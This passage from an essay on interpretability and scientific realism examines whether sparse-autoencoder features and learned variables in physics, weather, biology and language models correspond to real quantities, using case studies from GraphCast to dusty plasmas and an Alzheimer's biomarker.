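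Some of the results were physically odd. One version of the vortex direction had a separate value for each place in the flow. Subtracting it swapped regions of high and low pressure, whereas weakening a vortex should make the pressure more even. A version averaged over all places behaved more naturally but produced smaller vortices. When a flow was far from forming a vortex by itself, creating one required adding so much of the direction that it badly distorted the pressure and velocity.

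Fear and colleagues say they don't know whether Walrus makes a physically valid disturbance and then simulates what follows, or just alters the output to look more like a vortex. Researchers could test this by giving an early frame of the steered flow to the conventional simulator that produced the training data. If the vortex keeps growing in that simulator too, the disturbance was probably valid.

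Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, examined the same network with a sparse autoencoder and got less clear results. They ranked 22,528 features from a middle layer by how closely each followed enstrophy, the square of the vorticity summed over the whole flow. The best feature had a correlation of 0.85, but more than 2,000 features, about 10% of the total, passed the significance threshold of 0.30.

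That threshold was probably too low. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald set it by shuffling the enstrophy values in time, but enstrophy changes gradually, so any feature that steadily strengthens or fades during a simulation will correlate with it. A feature that only tracked elapsed time could easily pass.

The maps of where each feature was active were more informative. Early on, the same features marked the same parts of the flow in two fluids of different viscosity. Later, this similarity disappeared, and some features that had looked meaningful became noise. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald can't rule out that their tools caused this, but they conclude that we should be cautious about what such models have learned.

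The two studies of Walrus are compatible. Fear and colleagues built their direction from flows already sorted by whether they had vortices, while Rosenfeld and Sonnewald extracted features with an autoencoder and then looked for vorticity among them. A network could respond to a shift in the vortex direction without organizing its calculations around vorticity. Fear and colleagues also made their change just before the output, so little calculation followed it at each step.

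Engineers may find sparse features useful even if their physical meaning is unclear. Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, studied a network that simulates flow past a cylinder, which sheds vortices in a regular rhythm. Such a network can predict the right vortices but gradually fall out of step. Hu and colleagues looked for pairs of features that rise and fall a quarter of a cycle apart, like a cosine and a sine, and rotated each pair:

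(cos θ, sin θ) → (cos(θ + φ), sin(θ + φ))

This moves the rhythm forward by φ without changing its strength. The correction reduced the squared error by 26.1% with sparse features, 16.0% with principal components (the directions in which the internal numbers vary most) and 4.1% with the raw numbers. Simply scaling features or holding them at fixed values either had no effect or made the results much worse.

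Sparse features gave researchers better control of the network than two reasonable alternatives. But the target was the network's own forecast shifted in time, not a measured flow. The experiment therefore shows how well the network can be controlled, and leaves open whether the features correspond to anything in real fluids.

Biologists have used sparse autoencoders on protein language models, in studies such as Simon and Zou's InterPLM and a paper by Gujral and colleagues in PNAS. MacMillan and Ouellette cite this work as showing that the models learn and use biologically relevant concepts. Protein features need an additional check, because related proteins tend to share both a function and a sequence. If every zinc-binding protein in a sample came from one family, a feature for zinc binding would look the same as a feature for that family. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing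 the feature on zinc-binding proteins from unrelated families and on members of the original family that had lost the ability to bind zinc.

### Random features and repeated runs

A dictionary of thousands of features will probably contain some that match a known concept by chance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how serious this problem is, first on artificial data whose true patterns they knew. Each example was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding about 20 of 3,200 fixed patterns. When some patterns were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the patterns and the fourth recovered 43%.

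Almost all the patterns they did recover were common. This could be a problem for weather models, where people especially want to know how the network handles rare events.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, but prevented parts of them from learning. An autoencoder has an encoder, which computes how strong each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the patterns. One version kept the patterns fixed at random values, and another did the same with the encoder's weights. A third let the patterns move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder.

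| Version | Variation accounted for | Accuracy at detecting a concept from one feature | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Patterns kept near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random patterns | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.50 at detecting a concept. In the editing test, researchers might try to make the language model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that people in Paris speak French.

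They also scored automatically how interpretable the features are. One language model describes a feature from passages that activate it, and another uses the description to guess which of 100 passages activate the feature. The fully trained features scored 0.90, and those kept near their random starting points scored 0.88. A high score is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses.

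However, the patterns in the near-random version had more freedom than it might seem. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows it to turn by up to 37 degrees. A pattern could therefore become

0.8 × (random start) + 0.6 × (learned direction)

where the learned direction is at right angles to the start. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a meaningful direction would almost never lie within the permitted range of any starting point. That is correct, but a pattern could still lean a long way towards a meaningful direction without reaching it.

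The fixed random patterns are a cleaner comparison, and they did clearly worse at editing facts. But in a later layer of the same model, they scored 0.49 and the fully trained features scored 0.51. Even the versions with fixed patterns weren't entirely random, because the encoder could still learn which inputs should activate each pattern.

Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not the method itself. An autoencoder that clearly beat its partly random versions would have passed a meaningful test. Their numbers come from language models and may not carry over to weather models. Still, researchers could run the same check on GraphCast by fixing the dictionary at random and finding the feature that best detects cyclones. If that feature also scored about 0.48 and could strengthen Ida, we would have much less reason to think the original feature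 was special.

For a different comparison, MacMillan and Ouellette trained an autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. Many of the resulting features also had daily and yearly rhythms, because the weather does. So a seasonal feature isn't evidence that the network has learned anything, which is another reason to be careful about the sea-ice result. The strongest features from the trained network did look more like weather patterns, while those from the random one mostly marked particular regions. But the researchers judged this by eye, and comparing the best cyclone scores from the two networks would be more convincing.

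According to Korznikov and colleagues, Heap and colleagues had already found that sparse autoencoders pick out features in language models with random weights. They also cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. That difference is a good reason not to call the features any one autoencoder learns the network's basic units. It doesn't make the features false, since two maps can divide a country into different regions and both be accurate.

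The size of the dictionary also matters. GraphCast's best cyclone detectors came from dictionaries of 2,048 or 4,096 features, and MacMillan and Ouellette suspect that larger dictionaries split cyclones into regional types, such as hurricanes and typhoons. Both ways of dividing storms are reasonable, so it would be odd to ask which one GraphCast really uses. We should be more confident in a feature if repeated runs with different dictionary sizes produce it or a group of features that does the same job.

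### Two explanations that pass the same tests

Even if researchers find stable features, several explanations of what the network does with them may be consistent with every test. Consider a network that receives two yes-or-no inputs and outputs "yes" if exactly one of them is "yes". Here are two explanations of how it might work:

| Inputs | Output | Explanation A: at least one? not both? | Explanation B: only the first? only the second? |
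|---|---|---|---|
| no, no | no | no, yes | no, no |
| yes, no | yes | yes, yes | yes, no |
| no, yes | yes | yes, yes | no, yes |
| yes, yes | no | yes, no | no, no |

In explanation A, the network outputs "yes" if both of its internal answers are "yes", and in explanation B, if at least one is. If the network has a different internal state for each of the four pairs of inputs, and we can translate those states into answers however we like, we can make them fit either explanation.

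Interventions don't help us choose between A and B. To test A, we start with two "yes" inputs and change the answer to "not both?" from "no" to "yes". Under our translation, this means putting the network into a state labelled "yes, yes", such as the one for the inputs "yes, no". The network then outputs "yes", as A predicts. To test B, we start with two "no" inputs and change the answer to "only the first?" from "no" to "yes". This puts the network into the same state, so it again outputs "yes", as B predicts. The remaining changes work too, as long as we map any combination of answers that never normally occurs to a state with the right output.

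Here the translation does most of the calculation, much as a flexible probe can do a calculation that the network hasn't. Allowing only simple translations, such as weighted sums, rules out many rival explanations, but not all. For example, we can also write the rolling-ball network's prediction, x + 0.5v, as 0.75a + 0.25b, where a = x + v and b = x − v. Raising a by 2 without changing b raises the prediction by 1.5, as this formula implies, so an explanation in terms of a and b passes the test, as does the one in terms of position and speed.

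The cyclone feature may have the same ambiguity. It could represent the speed of the wind around the eye, or the pressure gradient that balances it. MacMillan and Ouellette found that the two change together. This is good evidence that the forecast is physically consistent, but it also means we can't tell from their experiment which one the feature represents.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network performs its own calculation, so researchers can discover it instead of just inventing plausible stories. They count an explanation as faithful if its intermediate steps, and not just its output, closely match the network's at each layer. This standard is sensible, but whether the steps match can still depend on how we translate between the explanation's steps and the network's.

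They agree that no method of interpretation is free of theory. Someone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that only a few features are active at a time and that they add together. The best explanation also depends on what people want it for. A rough one might be good enough to steer a forecast but not to guarantee that the model is safe.

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) offer a more practical defence. They think researchers should study networks as biologists study organisms, combining several kinds of evidence and testing rival explanations. Their main example is a study by Chris Olah and colleagues of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Olah's team identified a group of units that seemed to detect curves. They traced the group's connections back through five layers with about 50,000 weights, and found that early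 units detect simple edges and later units combine these into lines and then curves.

To rule out that the units were instead responding to particular curved objects, the team showed them artificial curves with different colours and fills. The units responded to all of these curves. One researcher then set the weights of a new network by hand, following the team's explanation, and the new network responded to images very much as the original did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, one that the explanation would probably have failed if it were false.

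It would be hard to pass that test with a vague account of curves, so passing it is stronger evidence than a good interpretability score. But it doesn't fully rule out rival explanations, because we could build one working network from explanation A and another from explanation B.

Kästner and Crook also answer the objection that large networks are too complicated to understand, and they give good reasons to expect progress in explaining them. Researchers don't have to examine every weight, because the same patterns often recur in many places. Unlike neuroscientists, they also know every connection in the network and can run any experiment on it they like.

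### What a match tells us about the world

Kästner and Crook describe knowledge of how a network is organized, including which parts do what and how they work together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly define interpretability as a field that explains models. Neither pair claims that understanding a weather model is enough to understand the weather.

When researchers match a feature to a known variable, their reasons for thinking the variable is real come from earlier science. MacMillan and Ouellette compared GraphCast's features with cyclones on maps that people had labelled and with sea ice records from the US National Snow and Ice Data Center. If no feature had matched the ice records, we would have concluded that GraphCast doesn't represent sea ice, not that there is no ice. Finding a variable in a network can't make us more certain it exists if we were already certain.

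Matches could still support the more general claim that the features of accurate networks tend to correspond to real variables. If nine out of ten features we could check did so, we would have some reason to trust one we couldn't check. This seems to be the best use a realist can make of these studies.

But the argument needs a fair sample of features. MacMillan and Ouellette found their cyclone feature by testing every feature in the dictionary and keeping the best. That works for finding a cyclone feature, but it is a bad way to estimate how many features are real. If 40 of the 4,096 features matched known phenomena, they would provide plenty of good examples but make up only 1% of the dictionary. Researchers could instead pick features at random, write down what each seems to represent, and test those guesses on new data.

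Some features have no counterpart in the atmosphere. MacMillan and Ouellette found several that are active at particular points of GraphCast's mesh, often regardless of the weather there. They call these "grid-locked" and think they reflect the network's design, which gives some points more long-range connections than others. Someone who didn't know about the mesh might have spent a long time looking for a physical cause.

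Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that we should expect real structure inside networks because the world has regularities, training data reflect them, and networks do well on new examples by learning them. This is plausible, but a network can also learn the regularities of a simulation. The physical model behind GraphCast's training data enforces a balance between gravity and vertical pressure, so when GraphCast's altered storms roughly obey the same balance, the network may have learned it from the physical model's equations. Those equations describe the air well, but we know that from physics rather than from GraphCast.

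A probe finds only what researchers look for, so they can also mislabel a feature without noticing. Suppose GraphCast uses a quantity that is high in most cyclones and also in some other storms. A search for cyclone features would still pick it out, with an imperfect score. The best score was far from perfect, and the errors might be more informative than the successes. If the false alarms were storms that shared some physical property, "cyclone" would be the wrong name for the feature.

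### Decodable, used and real

Researchers often say that a network "knows" or "has learned" a variable, which could mean several things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of internal numbers represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and the network must be able to misrepresent the property. The third criterion means that if we insert the pattern where the property is absent, the network should respond as if it were present.

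We can call X "decodable" if a probe or feature recovers it on new examples better than suitable controls, such as random labels or an untrained network. To call X "used by the network", we also need interventions that change the predictions as a change in X should, while changes of the same size in random directions don't. To call X "a variable of the system", we need evidence from outside the network.

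| Finding | Decodable? | Used by the network? | A variable of the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea ice in GraphCast | Perhaps, but the match may be only seasonal | Not shown | Yes, from observations of the ice |
| Cyclones in GraphCast | Yes, with many errors | Probably, since changing the feature changes the storm | Yes, from observations of storms |
| Vortices in Walrus's shear flows | Partly | Probably, though some steered flows are unphysical | Yes, from the equations of the simulation |
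| Fluid vortices in Walrus's chemical simulation | No, there are none to decode | The vortex direction changes the output | No |

The chemical simulation is the clearest example of why these claims need different words. Researchers could control the network's output using a direction named after vortices, even though the simulated system has no vortices.

The two steering studies also differ in how well they test for misrepresentation. Fear and colleagues added a direction to the internal representation, and vortices appeared in a smooth flow. MacMillan and Ouellette multiplied a feature that was already active, so they could make GraphCast predict a stronger Ida but couldn't have created a hurricane where the feature was zero. Adding the cyclone pattern over a calm stretch of warm ocean would be a harder test.

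A network may respond to a strong push in a direction that it hardly relies on in normal operation, so steering it with a feature doesn't quite show that it uses the feature, either. To find out whether GraphCast needs its cyclone feature, researchers could set the feature to zero in forecasts of many past storms and compare the errors with those from removing other features of similar strength. If the cyclone forecasts got much worse and the rest of the forecast stayed about as accurate, it would be right to say that the network uses the feature.

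## When a model offers a variable that science had not named

We would still believe in hurricanes if GraphCast had no cyclone feature, because we have other evidence for them. A variable that science has never named lacks such independent evidence, so the case for it has to come from the model and from follow-up research. Completely new variables are rare, though. Most of the best-known examples involve a familiar quantity in an unfamiliar role.

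### Angles measured from the Sun

In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) built a network called SciNet to imitate how physicists reason. Its encoder compresses observations of a system into a few numbers, and its decoder uses only those numbers to answer a question about the system. Researchers can then plot the numbers and compare them with known quantities.

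In one experiment, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, taken from 3,665 simulated weekly observations. It compressed each pair of angles into two numbers and predicted the angles for up to 50 weeks ahead, with a typical error below 0.4% of a full circle. Each number was a weighted sum of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, although the training data contained only angles seen from Earth.

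The result resembles Copernicus's discovery partly because of a restriction the researchers had added. From one week to the next, the network could change its two numbers only by adding a constant to each. In the simulation, both planets moved in circles at a steady speed, so seen from the Sun, Earth advances about 6.9° every week and Mars about 3.7°. Seen from Earth, Mars can move backwards by about 2.5° in a week when Earth overtakes it, and forwards by about 5° when it is on the far side of the Sun. The Earth-centred angle of Mars therefore breaks the rule that the Sun-centred angles obey. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) repeated the experiment and got the same result, again with the hidden variables required to change at a steady rate.

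The network also had to find only one of the two Sun-centred angles, that of Mars. Earth's angle was already in the input, apart from a half turn, because the Sun's direction from Earth is exactly opposite to Earth's direction from the Sun.

Iten and colleagues write that what makes a good representation is "a choice we have to make", not a property of the physical system. A realist can answer that they chose only a simple rule, that the variables should change steadily, and that the planets' own motion makes Sun-centred angles obey it. But those angles obey it only in the simulation. The real Mars speeds up when it is closer to the Sun, so its true angle doesn't advance steadily. A steadily advancing angle would describe an imaginary Mars that always moves at the real planet's average speed. With more realistic data, the same rule would therefore favour the imaginary planet's position over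 the real one's.

### A pendulum with two unexplained variables

In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to find a system's state variables from video instead of angles. State variables are the quantities that together determine what a system will do next. A double pendulum, in which one arm swings from the end of another, has four: the angle of each arm and how fast each angle is changing.

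Kramer describes the method in *Learning state variables for physical systems*. A first network learns to predict the next video frames. The researchers then use the distances between neighbouring points in the network's internal representation to estimate how many variables that representation needs. Doubling the search radius around a point takes in about twice as many neighbours if the points lie along a line, four times as many if they lie on a surface, and 2ᵈ times as many if there are d variables. A second network then compresses the representation into that number of variables.

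For the double pendulum, the estimate was 4.7, according to Columbia Engineering (2022). Hod Lipson, the laboratory's director, called this close enough to the correct answer, four. But a researcher who didn't know the answer would round 4.7 to five, unless they assumed that every position comes with a velocity and the total must be even. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) reports that the same method, rerun as a baseline, gave 3.52 for the double pendulum and only 4.46 for an elastic one, which has six state variables. A newer method gave 4.02 and 6.00. So we should treat the original team's results for systems with no known answer, such as 8 variables for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire, as rough estimates.

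The variables themselves were harder to interpret. Two of them roughly matched the angles of the arms. The team compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations of known quantities, but none fitted well. Whenever they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but different ones.

The two unidentified variables are probably complicated mixtures of the pendulum's angles and velocities, though Columbia Engineering presented the result as "alternative physics". We could replace the angles and velocities with such mixtures without changing any prediction, just as we could with the rolling ball's position and speed. A structural realist could reasonably believe that the pendulum has four state variables, but the experiment gives no reason to believe in these particular four. Kramer adds that they have no units and may not be physical variables at all.

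Researchers have since made the variables easier to recognize by adding constraints. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) describes the states found without extra constraints as "highly disorganized", and gets much smoother ones by requiring smoothness. Iten and colleagues made the same sort of choice when they required their variables to change at a steady rate.

### Forces between particles of dust

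Both of those experiments had known answers. In *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023) studied real particles whose forces nobody could write down exactly. (PNAS published the paper in 2025 as *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*.) In the laboratory, the particles were charged plastic spheres about a hundredth of a millimetre wide, floating in a gas of ions and electrons, a mixture called a dusty plasma.

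Ions stream down past each negatively charged sphere and leave a region of positive charge, called a wake, below it. The wake of an upper sphere can attract a lower one while the lower one repels the upper, so the two forces aren't equal and opposite. Physicists call such forces non-reciprocal.

The researchers tracked between 9 and 18 particles in each of five experiments and assumed that

acceleration = forces from other particles + force from the surroundings − γ × velocity

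with each force divided by the particle's mass. One network computed each of the three terms. Together they predicted the horizontal accelerations in unseen data with an R² above 0.99. Yu and colleagues point out that this shows only that the sum is right, since an error in one term could cancel an error in another.

They therefore estimated each particle's mass in two ways. The first used the drag term. In this gas, γ = 12.2P/d, where P is the pressure in pascals and d is the diameter in thousandths of a millimetre. At a pressure of 1 pascal, a γ of 0.95 per second means a diameter of about 12.8, and the density of the plastic then gives the mass. The second estimate used the forces between particles. When two particles are at the same height, the forces on them are equal and opposite, so if one accelerates 2.6 times as much as the other, the other must have 2.6 times its mass. The two estimates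 agreed well. They came from separate networks, but both were trained on the same recordings, so this is a weaker check than weighing the particles would have been.

The results contradicted two standard assumptions. In the simplest theory, a particle's charge is proportional to its diameter, and so to the cube root of its mass. Yu and colleagues found that charge grew as mass to a power between 0.30 and 0.80, with larger powers at higher pressure. If one particle has eight times the mass of another, the theory gives it twice the charge, but a power of 0.80 gives it more than five times the charge. They also found that the distance over which the force fades depends on particle size, whereas theorists had usually assumed that it depends only on the plasma.

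To check whether the method itself had produced these deviations, Yu and colleagues simulated particles that obeyed the standard assumptions and analysed them in the same way. The method recovered the simulated masses and charges accurately, which is good evidence that the unexpected charges are real. But it underestimated the fading distance by 35% when the simulation included wakes, and they warn that this distance needs careful interpretation. They can't explain the result about charge. Collisions between ions and atoms would naturally explain an effect of pressure, but they should make the power smaller than a third, not larger. The five experiments also covered only three pressures.

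The researchers got the charge by fitting a textbook formula that includes it to the forces the network had learned, not by examining the network's internals. As in Lemos and colleagues' work on gravity, the design already had a place for forces. Developing that design took more than a year of weekly meetings, according to Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* (2025). The design also limits what the networks can find. Yu and Burton report that the model fails where the force between two particles depends on others nearby.

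The paper won one of PNAS's annual Cozzarelli Prizes (Emory University, *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics*, 2026). A follow-up from the same laboratory, *Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports on small clusters of particles that sit in an orderly pattern, suddenly fly apart, or "melt", and settle again. Before a three-particle cluster melted, it swelled and shrank about 7.4 times a second and bobbed up and down about 14.6 times a second. The vertical motion also contained a weaker rhythm at half its main frequency.

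In simulations with wakes, that weaker rhythm appeared. When the researchers removed the wakes, making the forces reciprocal, the rhythm disappeared, and the cluster melted only with an unrealistic amount of random noise. As expected, an 18-particle cluster didn't have the rhythm, because its inner and outer particles move in opposite directions. So non-reciprocal forces explain vertical motion, which the 2023 networks never learned to predict. But Shu and colleagues used a hand-built model of the wakes and nearly identical particles, so they didn't test the new claims about size and charge.

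### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire and the neuroscience company Prima Mente reported a possible new sign of Alzheimer's disease in the blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines Pleiades, a Prima Mente model with 7 billion weights trained on human DNA and the chemical marks on it (methylation). Blood contains short pieces of DNA from dead cells. Prima Mente had used Pleiades's internal representation to train a classifier on blood from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's.

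Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, so the team expected methylation to matter most. They trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments. Researchers already used fragment length to look for cancer, but Goodfire reports that nobody had systematically applied it to Alzheimer's.

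The team then worked without Pleiades. They calculated seven statistics about fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in the training group. They built a simple formula from these 11 and tested it on 25 people from a different study. The formula's score was the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so guessing would score 0.5.

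| Information used | Score on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The result for fragment length is promising, but the true score could be only slightly better than guessing. The intervals also overlap so much that we can't be confident fragment length beats methylation.

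The combined formula scored 0.51 on data from people with Parkinson's disease. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the formula might distinguish Alzheimer's from other diseases. It might also mean that the formula doesn't work on blood that another laboratory collected and processed. We could find out which by testing it on data from Alzheimer's patients from that same laboratory.

Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect either the disease or how researchers collected the data. If a clinic let patients' samples stand longer than those of healthy volunteers, and this changed the fragments, the classifier would have learned a real difference between the samples that had nothing to do with Alzheimer's. Goodfire reported that validation in larger groups was under way and, in a separate account of the project, described experimental validation and US regulatory approval as goals.

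### Searching for concepts without a list

Pleiades led researchers to a quantity they could already measure. Other researchers have tried to use sparse autoencoders to find concepts that nobody has specified. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on a general-purpose vision model. Some features picked out the heads and fins of fish without any labels for body parts.

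They also studied *Heliconius* butterflies, in which different subspecies imitate each other's appearance. To find features worth showing to a biologist, they scored each one by

selectivity = 2 × |p − 0.5|

where p is the chance that the feature is stronger in a random butterfly of one subspecies than in a random butterfly of the other. A feature with p = 0.9 scores 0.8, and a useless one scores 0. The top features matched markings that experts already use to tell the subspecies apart. This was a rediscovery, as Beattie and colleagues say themselves, and they leave the search for unknown traits to future work. It does show that the ranking can lead an expert to a real trait quickly. A new marking would also be easy to check, because the expert could look at the butterfly.

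In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to the output of AlphaEarth, a model that summarizes a year of satellite images of each ten-metre square of land in 64 numbers. They compared the autoencoder's features with maps of 20 groups of concepts, such as water and cropland, and found that most features matched none of them.

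Benson and colleagues also trained an autoencoder whose dictionary stayed fixed at random values, because earlier work had shown how well random dictionaries can do. Its features matched similarly few concepts, so a feature that matches nothing on the maps is not by itself a sign of undiscovered geography. The learned dictionary did reconstruct the 64 numbers much better, leaving an eighth as much of the variation unexplained, so it had captured something about the data. Benson and colleagues tried using the features to find subtypes of vegetation and to flag unfamiliar places, but concluded that neither use was reliable enough yet.

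### Three tests for a new variable

These cases suggest three tests. The first is whether we can measure the variable without the network. Sequencing machines measure the length of DNA fragments, but nobody knows how to measure the pendulum's two unexplained variables except by running the program that produced them. The case for Perrin's molecules met a more demanding version of this test, because several unrelated methods gave similar values.

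The second test is whether the variable predicts something the network wasn't trained on. Predicting the same diagnosis in a new group of patients is only a step in this direction. The result would be stronger if fragment length predicted how fast a patient's memory will decline. The hidden charges in interatomic potentials did something like this when they predicted how atoms respond to an electric field.

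Finally, we can ask whether changing the variable in the world changes the outcome. Steering a network or changing a simulation doesn't answer this question.

| Candidate | Can we measure it without the network? | Does it predict something new? | Does changing it in the world change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun-centred angle of Mars | Yes, astronomers did so centuries ago | Iten and colleagues didn't test this | Nobody can move Mars |
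| The pendulum's two unexplained variables | No | No evidence | No evidence |
| Non-reciprocal forces in dusty plasma | Yes, earlier experiments measured them | Yes, the extra rhythm in the vertical motion | Only in simulation |
| The new relation between charge and mass | Not yet | No evidence | No evidence |
| Fragment length in Alzheimer's | Yes, by sequencing | Only the same diagnosis in new people | No evidence |
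| Butterfly markings | Yes, by looking | No evidence | No evidence |

No candidate passed all three, and scientists already knew the ones that did best. The new relation between charge and mass is probably the most interesting to test next. Experimenters could choose particles of sizes absent from the networks' training data, predict their charges from the relation, and measure those charges without using the networks.

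The third test is sometimes impossible, as with Mars, and not having run it isn't evidence against a variable. It also tests a different claim from the first test. Fragment length is a property of blood samples, but we don't yet know whether it has anything to do with Alzheimer's. To find out, researchers would need to change the disease process and see whether the fragments change too. GEN, a biotechnology publication, reports that Prima Mente hopes to design treatments as well as diagnostic tests, so it may eventually be able to run such an experiment.

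### Whether passing shows more than usefulness

An instrumentalist could accept that a variable had passed all three tests and still see no reason to believe in it. On this view, an independent measurement is another instrument reading that fits the model, a successful new prediction shows that the variable is useful for more tasks, and a successful experiment shows us how to produce a result. All of this is worth having whether or not the variable exists.

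The realist can answer that a variable's usefulness on one task is easy to explain, because training selected the network for performance on that task. Training doesn't explain why the same variable should also work for a different task, or match the readings of an instrument that had no part in the training. If the variable is real, we should expect both.

How much this adds depends on how likely the variable was to be real beforehand. Suppose an autoencoder has thousands of unnamed features, and only one in a thousand corresponds to a real variable. A real variable passes each test 80% of the time, and a spurious one 5% of the time. By Bayes's formula, the probability that a feature is real rises from 0.1% to about 1.6% after it passes one test, 20% after two and 80% after three. So we shouldn't be convinced by one successful test, though we could be by three. As with Perrin's measurements,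 the calculation assumes that the tests go wrong independently, which would be false if a difference in how clinics handle blood affected every study of fragment length.

Van Fraassen could accept this whole calculation with "fits everything we observe" in place of "real", so the realist's answer doesn't refute constructive empiricism.

This argument is more effective against the more common view that atoms are real but the variables inside networks are only tools. People who hold this view believe in atoms because atoms passed tests of this kind. If an unnamed variable from a network also passed, these people would have to explain why its origin matters. Its origin seems a poor reason for doubt, since chemists arrived at some good hypotheses by guesswork, and nobody holds that against a hypothesis once independent experiments have confirmed it.
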